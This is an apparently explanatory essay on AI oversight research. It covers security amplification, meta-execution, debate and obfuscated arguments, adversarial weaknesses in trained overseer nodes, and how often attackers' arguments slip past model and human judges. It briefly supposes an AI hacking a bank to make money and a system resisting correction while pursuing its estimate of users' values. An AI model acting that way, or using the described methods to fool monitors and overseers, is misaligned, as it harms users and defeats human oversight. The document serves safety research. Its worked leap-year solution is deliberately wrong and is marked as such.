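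These numbers correspond to about 27 and 100 bits. By a common estimate, English text carries roughly one bit per letter, so 27 bits is a question of about five words and 100 bits is a sentence of about twenty. The conversion is crude because some questions are far more common than others of the same length, but it shows how small the parts would have to be. A persuasive paragraph of 100 words would be about 500 bits. Christiano accepts that this leaves an "impoverished overseer" who can respond only to the billion most common questions. He also says that his definition of complexity can't be the right one and expects someone to find a better one.

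### Why an attacker's tries are not random draws

Attacks can be as complex as Christiano assumes even though attacker models often find a jailbreak within a few dozen queries. An attacker model doesn't draw its texts from μ. It has learned from a great deal of persuasive writing, and even its first draft is something that a person picking questions at random would almost never produce. If a successful argument has a complexity of 500 bits, finding it would take about 2⁵⁰⁰ random draws, even if the attacker needed only 24 tries.

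Christiano's definition can take this into account. If an attacker produces question Q with probability η(Q), he measures the attacker's complexity by the largest value of

log [η(Q) / μ(Q)].

This is roughly the logarithm of the number of draws from μ needed to get one draw from the attacker. An attacker that writes the 500-bit argument with probability 1/24 still has a complexity of at least 495 bits.

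Testing an overseer on 100 million random questions therefore gives almost no evidence about how they would respond to a whole argument from an attacker model, because the questions would include no such argument. The test is useful only if splitting the questions works and nodes see only simple ones. In that case, skill at writing persuasive prose helps the attacker little, since no node reads the prose.

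The attacker may still be able to influence which simple questions the nodes ask, so even one rare weakness matters. Suppose one question reliably makes H misbehave and has a one-in-a-billion chance of coming up. A test of 100 million random questions has about a 90% chance of missing it, but an attacker who knows the question only has to find an input that leads a node to ask it. Christiano suggests that nodes could randomly vary what they write, which would make them harder to steer to an exact phrase. That wouldn't help much if H reacts to an idea however it is worded.

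### A maths solution judged whole and in parts

Meta-execution, Christiano's method for splitting questions, stores everything as short messages that contain pointers to other messages. A node sees only a pointer's label, such as [1], not its contents. It can open the pointer, ask a copy of itself a question, or send an answer to the node that asked. Each action uses part of a limited budget.

An invented example shows what this does to a persuasive remark. Someone asks how many days passed between 1 January 1900 and 1 January 1904 and receives this solution:

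1. Four years passed, 1900 to 1903.
2. 1900 was a leap year, because 1900 is divisible by 4.
3. The other three years had 365 days each.
4. 366 + 3 × 365 = 1,461, so 1,461 days passed.
5. A professor of astronomy has checked this elegant solution and found no errors.

The professor doesn't exist, and the right answer is 1,460. A year ending in 00 is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, so 1900 wasn't one.

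A judge who reads the whole solution also sees the endorsement, and might accept the answer because of it or check line 2 less carefully. Hwang and colleagues found that remarks like line 5 led several of the model judges they tested to give wrong solutions higher scores.

In meta-execution, the top node sees only the question "Is solution [S] to problem [P] correct?" It might ask the following questions, with a different copy answering each one.

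| Question | What the copy reads | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is line 5 a step in the calculation? | Line 5 | No |
| Does 366 + 3 × 365 equal 1,461? | The sum | Yes |
| Did 1901, 1902 and 1903 have 365 days each? | The three years | Yes |
| Was 1900 a leap year? | The year | Yes |
| Do these steps give the number of days? | A summary of the steps | Yes |

The professor's endorsement no longer affects the copies that check the steps. The copy that reads line 5 isn't told which solution the professor supposedly checked, and it reports only that the line isn't a step. The other copies don't see the word "elegant" either, because they receive plain questions instead of the author's prose. A copy given a single sum to check, without any distracting text, would probably also have caught a mistake in the addition.

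The false premise survives because many people believe that every fourth year is a leap year, and a copy that makes the same mistake will answer that 1900 was one, however neutral the question is. Splitting the question further could even make things worse, since the true answer to "Is 1900 divisible by 4?" is yes, which seems to confirm that it was a leap year. A node could catch the error by looking up the full rule, but nothing in the tree marks this claim as the one to check.

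Leaving out the endorsement can also be a mistake, because a real one would be good evidence. To use it, the top node would have to establish whether it was genuine. If the subquestion is instead "How often is a solution right when a professor has checked it?", the answer could make a false endorsement count as evidence, even though the question is reasonable. Splitting the question therefore makes it possible to check the steps without the endorsement's influence, but whether this happens depends on the subquestions.

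### Arguments that stay convincing

Splitting a question into parts seems most promising against attacks that depend on exact wording. If a phrase makes an agent fail, copies of the agent that each read one word can work out what a sentence means without any of them seeing the phrase. Christiano is less sure that splitting stops what he calls an unreasonably compelling argument, which convinces people without being good evidence for its conclusion. He worries that an AI smarter than people could find such arguments for almost any position. Cutting the argument into words doesn't help, because some copy eventually has to decide whether the conclusion follows.

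Christiano suggests making this decision more abstract. A node asks, "Does [x] follow from [a] and [b]?" and has copies look into the parts, rather than reading the premises and the conclusion and going with its intuition. This leaves a record of how the tree evaluated the argument, which another node can examine without reading the original text. Christiano's test is whether a person who fully understood how they were convinced would still think they should have been.

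If the record looks sound but the conclusion is wrong, the trick may lie inside one step, and splitting that step further may expose it. Or the record itself may mislead the node that examines it. A third node could examine how the second reached its verdict, but the new record might mislead it too. Let a₀ be the argument, a₁ the record of someone evaluating a₀, a₂ the record of someone evaluating a₁, and so on. If all of these are convincing, the argument defeats every round of splitting. Christiano calls this a fixed point. If one exists, attacking the tree will never be harder than finding that argument, however many rounds developers add.

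Christiano has trouble imagining a plainly wrong argument that stays convincing under this much scrutiny. He also isn't sure such an argument would count as an attack, since it seems to convince people for reasons they endorse.

The leap-year solution comes close to being a fixed point, though. To someone who believes the simple rule, the solution looks right, and so do the record of its evaluation and the record of evaluating that record. More reflection won't reveal the exception for century years if nobody in the tree knows about it. Fixed points of this modest kind may exist wherever people share a false belief, and an attacker who knows about the overseers' false belief can exploit it. But the result is only a failure of judgement. Christiano is mainly worried about arguments that turn nodes against the group, and it is harder to think of a fixed point that would do that.

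For intuitions that people can't explain or break down, he suggests asking about several variants of a case and treating the person's reaction as one piece of evidence among others. This should help when a reaction depends on the wording of the question. It wouldn't help with the leap year example, because someone who is wrong about 1900 will be wrong about 1800 too.

### What splitting takes away

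Wei Dai, who has debated these proposals with Christiano at length, argues that splitting would throw away much of the judgement that is the reason for starting with a human. He compares it to translation, where a fluent speaker can translate a sentence without being able to write down everything they know about the language. If each node sees only a word or two, that knowledge never gets used. Christiano accepts this loss. He thinks that after enough splitting, the tree may lose the human's knowledge of French entirely and may have to use a dictionary.

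Wei Dai expects the same to happen to a person's understanding of what other people want. To be helpful, someone has to notice when a request is ambiguous and weigh its wording against what the other person probably cares about, and people also can't put much of this knowledge into words. He thinks a system that works through a tree of tiny questions would take requests too literally without detecting the error. For example, someone might ask an AI to make money, and it might hack into a bank because it doesn't know the person would object.

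Christiano replies that this would be incompetence rather than an attempt to work against the user, and that a capable system could probably avoid it. He hopes that an honest system that accepts correction could learn what it lacks from outside sources, including other people. Wei Dai answers that the same dilemma would arise with those people. If the system asks them large questions, it might accidentally corrupt them, and if it asks only tiny ones, it won't learn what it needs.

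Christiano gave $5,000 for Wei Dai's post and the surrounding discussion in *Prize for probable problems* (2018), a contest for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. He wrote there that learning from human experts raises problems that may not all have "clean answers".

Seeing the whole question also helps people notice manipulation. An unnamed professor's endorsement of a simple sum is odd enough to make a careful reader suspicious, but no copy in the example received both the endorsement and the sum. William Saunders similarly thought, in the contest, that limiting what each node sees might make it harder for the system to detect malicious inputs, so the system as a whole would lose some of the security that the nodes gain.

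Saunders was adding to an objection that won $3,000 for a commenter called eric_langlois. Nodes in meta-execution can store information and follow instructions, so together they can carry out any computation. An attacker might therefore write an input that works like a computer program, and the nodes might run it one harmless step at a time, giving the attacker control of the result. The commenter compared this to return-oriented programming, a hacking technique that makes a program run pieces of its own code in an order the attacker chooses. The commenter gave no example of such an input, but listed several systems that turned out to be able to run arbitrary programs although nobody had designed them to.

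The complexity argument assumes that a group behaves well if all its members do, which Christiano himself regards as an open question. In one of his examples, one node asks what the user wants, and another asks which behaviour would be best according to those values. Although both questions seem innocent, a system that acts on the second answer might pursue its own estimate of the user's values and resist correction, because correction would interfere with that pursuit.

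Wei Dai also doubts that testing can make a system secure, because testers can't find every weakness that a more intelligent attacker could find. The testers also rely on a person to recognise failures, so they won't learn to look for any that the person can't recognise. Christiano answers that security amplification is supposed to make all bad inputs harder to find, without anyone having to discover each weakness. This is a reasonable answer for later rounds, but the evidence that the first overseer is secure would still come from testers, and a strong attacker model might find simple questions that the testers would never try.

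Christiano later added a note to his proposal saying it was now clear that meta-execution "on its own can't work", though he still found the basic approach plausible. In *Prize for probable problems*, he said that an earlier comment had forced him to lower his goals for security amplification, but that the scheme survived in a slightly different form. The complexity argument therefore describes what a secure way of splitting questions would have to achieve, which meta-execution alone does not.

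### Flaws that nobody can locate

Even if no node ever met an attack, the tree could still accept a false argument. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested AI debate with people as both debaters and judges. The debaters split their arguments into parts, and each round followed only one part. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that debate follows a single path because the version of an argument a person can judge may be far too long to write out, even when an AI has a short version that it can check itself.

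The researchers found that a dishonest debater could often construct an "obfuscated argument", which contains a fatal error that neither side can locate. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that mathematicians know is a product of smaller primes but that nobody has factored. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factors below some number X and none above X, and therefore none at all. At least one of these claims must be false, but an honest debater who could reliably tell which one could also factor the number.

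Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a debate, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of this form. But as far as they could tell, it was possible to construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying, and these arguments were much harder to distinguish from honest ones.

If one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong, a judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1% chance of finding it. The judge could reject every long argument in which a single error would invalidate the conclusion, but that would also mean rejecting some honest arguments. If a judge is 99% sure of each of 30 steps, and the chances of error are independent, the judge can be only 74% sure that all the steps are right.

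Barnes and Christiano think this may be an important limit on iterated amplification as well as on debate. The tree gets the wrong answer because no node happens to look at the faulty step. This can happen even when every node is honest and careful and every foundational question is simple enough to be safe in Christiano's sense. The attack needs no flattery, credentials or emotional appeals.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a different form of debate to deal with this. One AI, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. Another, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, gaining points if it is right and losing them if it is wrong. The process repeats with that subclaim, and at the end a person judges one simple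 claim.

Without finding the flaw, the estimator can lower its probabilities for the subclaims to reflect its doubt. If the prover doesn't know where the flaw is either, it can't tell which estimates are wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator can hold a dishonest prover to roughly zero points on average, using a similar amount of computation. The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper contained a mistake, which they fixed by redefining stability, one of the theorem's conditions.

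An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't have a large effect on the conclusion. Suppose a conclusion holds only if 30 independent steps are all correct. If the estimator lowers the probability of each step from 99.9% to 98%, the probability of the conclusion falls from 97% to 55%. If the conclusion instead needs at least three of five independent pieces of evidence to be correct, lowering the probability of each from 90% to 88% reduces the probability of the conclusion only from 99.1% to 98.6%. An honest prover with no stable argument loses even when its claim is true. This is a safe way to fail, but it means giving up many correct answers.

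After reading a summary of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Beth Barnes was impressed by the proof but didn't think it should much change people's views on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Irving agreed. The original difficulty was telling honest arguments from dishonest ones, and a judge could always have stayed safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated.

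Irving made two other points in that discussion that bear more directly on persuasion. First, the prover and the estimator must be similarly capable, because a much stronger prover could make arguments that the estimator can't defend against. An outside attacker with a better model would have this advantage. Second, systematic bias in human judgement can make the scheme unsafe even if the debate works as intended. Irving called this "a big issue", though he thought it might be possible to find protocols robust to some kinds of systematic error. In the prover-estimator protocol, for example, if the person who judges the final claim believes that 1900 was a leap year, the side that says so will win the points.

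It is also unclear whether AI can learn to take part in such debates honestly. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes the first complete attempt to train models this way, using small open models and questions about long passages. The models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed nothing useful, and honest reasoning didn't emerge. Guan and Hou think the cause is a mismatch between the theory and the way training works, and that the models' small size doesn't fully explain the failure. But the model they started from had only about a billion parameters, and before training it sometimes failed even to give a valid probability. They also trained the estimator to give accurate probabilities, whereas in the theory it tries to win points from the prover. The result shows that the protocol is hard to put into practice, but it is weak evidence about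 what larger models would do.

### Nodes with weaknesses of their own

Most of these arguments treat the nodes as people, or as perfect copies of people. In practice almost every node would be a trained model, so an attack could succeed without fooling any person. Christiano notes that security amplification can remove only the weaknesses that came from the human, not those that training introduces.

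Suppose a model normally applies the leap year rule correctly but gets it wrong whenever a certain odd string appears next to the date, a weakness no person has. An attacker includes the string in the question, and a node running the model replies in ordinary English that 1900 was a leap year. The node above receives only the reply. Even a person who read that reply would have no reason to suspect an attack, because the string is in a message further down the tree.

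Training might therefore limit how secure the tree can become. Each round of splitting that multiplies the difficulty of an attack adds some number of bits, g, on a logarithmic scale. If the difficulty is s bits before a round and finding a weakness in the newly trained model takes d bits' worth of searching, then afterwards it is at most

min(s + g, d).

If d is 15 bits, or about 33,000 attempts, more rounds of splitting can't raise the difficulty above that. To raise it further, developers would have to make the trained models themselves more robust.

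*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, rates the risk as medium for the imitation-based form of iterated amplification and high for methods that reward a model for satisfying a learned overseer. Those rewards give the model an incentive to exploit the overseer's weaknesses. In iterated amplification, a node has an incentive to avoid questions that would make its copies fail, but if one part of the tree does go wrong, its reply could "infect" the rest. Both ratings are subjective estimates.

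A model can be very good at a task and still have such weaknesses. The same work describes an attack on KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The researchers trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power that went into KataGo itself. The opponent won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of the program. A tree built from copies of one model would have a weakness like this at every node.

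### What a human check adds

A person who reviews the model's verdicts could catch some of these failures. How much this helps depends on whether the same arguments fool both of them. Suppose that an attacker writes arguments for wrong answers, and that 20% of them fool the model judge and 20% fool the human judge. If the correlation between the two kinds of failure is r, the share of arguments that fool both judges is

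0.2² + r × 0.2 × 0.8.

The table shows this share for three correlations. The last two columns show the chance that at least one argument fools both judges if the attacker can test 5 or 50 independent arguments on them.

| Correlation | Fool both judges | Fool the human, among those that fool the model | Success within 5 tries | Success within 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 20% | 18% | 87% |
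| 0.15 | 6.4% | 32% | 28% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 60% | 47% | Over 99% |

The middle value is close to the agreement between models and people on ChangeMyView, and 0.5 is somewhat above the correlation Shi and colleagues found for ordinary errors. With one try, adding the human cuts the attacker's chance of success from 20% to 4% if the failures are unrelated, but only to 12% if the correlation is 0.5. With 50 tries against both judges, the attacker will probably succeed whatever the correlation.

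Limiting access to the human greatly reduces the attacker's chance of success. Suppose the attacker can test 50 arguments on the model but can show only one to the human. It will almost certainly find an argument that fools the model, so its overall chance is about the figure in the third column. At a correlation of zero, that chance falls from 87% to 20%, but at 0.5 it is still 60%. A more careful human also helps. If only 1% of arguments fool the human, and the two judges' failures are unrelated, an attacker that tries 50 arguments on both succeeds about 10% of the time.

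Fifty rewordings of one argument wouldn't be independent, so the attacker might do worse than the table suggests. The 20% might also reflect differences between readers. If a fifth of readers believe every argument of this kind and the rest believe none, the attacker gains nothing by showing the same reader more arguments. But an attacker that learns from its failures could do better than one that picks arguments at random.

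In a large tree, people could review only a small sample of the verdicts. If they check a random 1%, an argument that fools the model has a 99% chance of going unread. Review at this rate would mainly expose attackers who keep trying. If an attacker's arguments reach 50 nodes, there is about a 40% chance that a person will read at least one of them, and that person would then have to recognise it as an attack.
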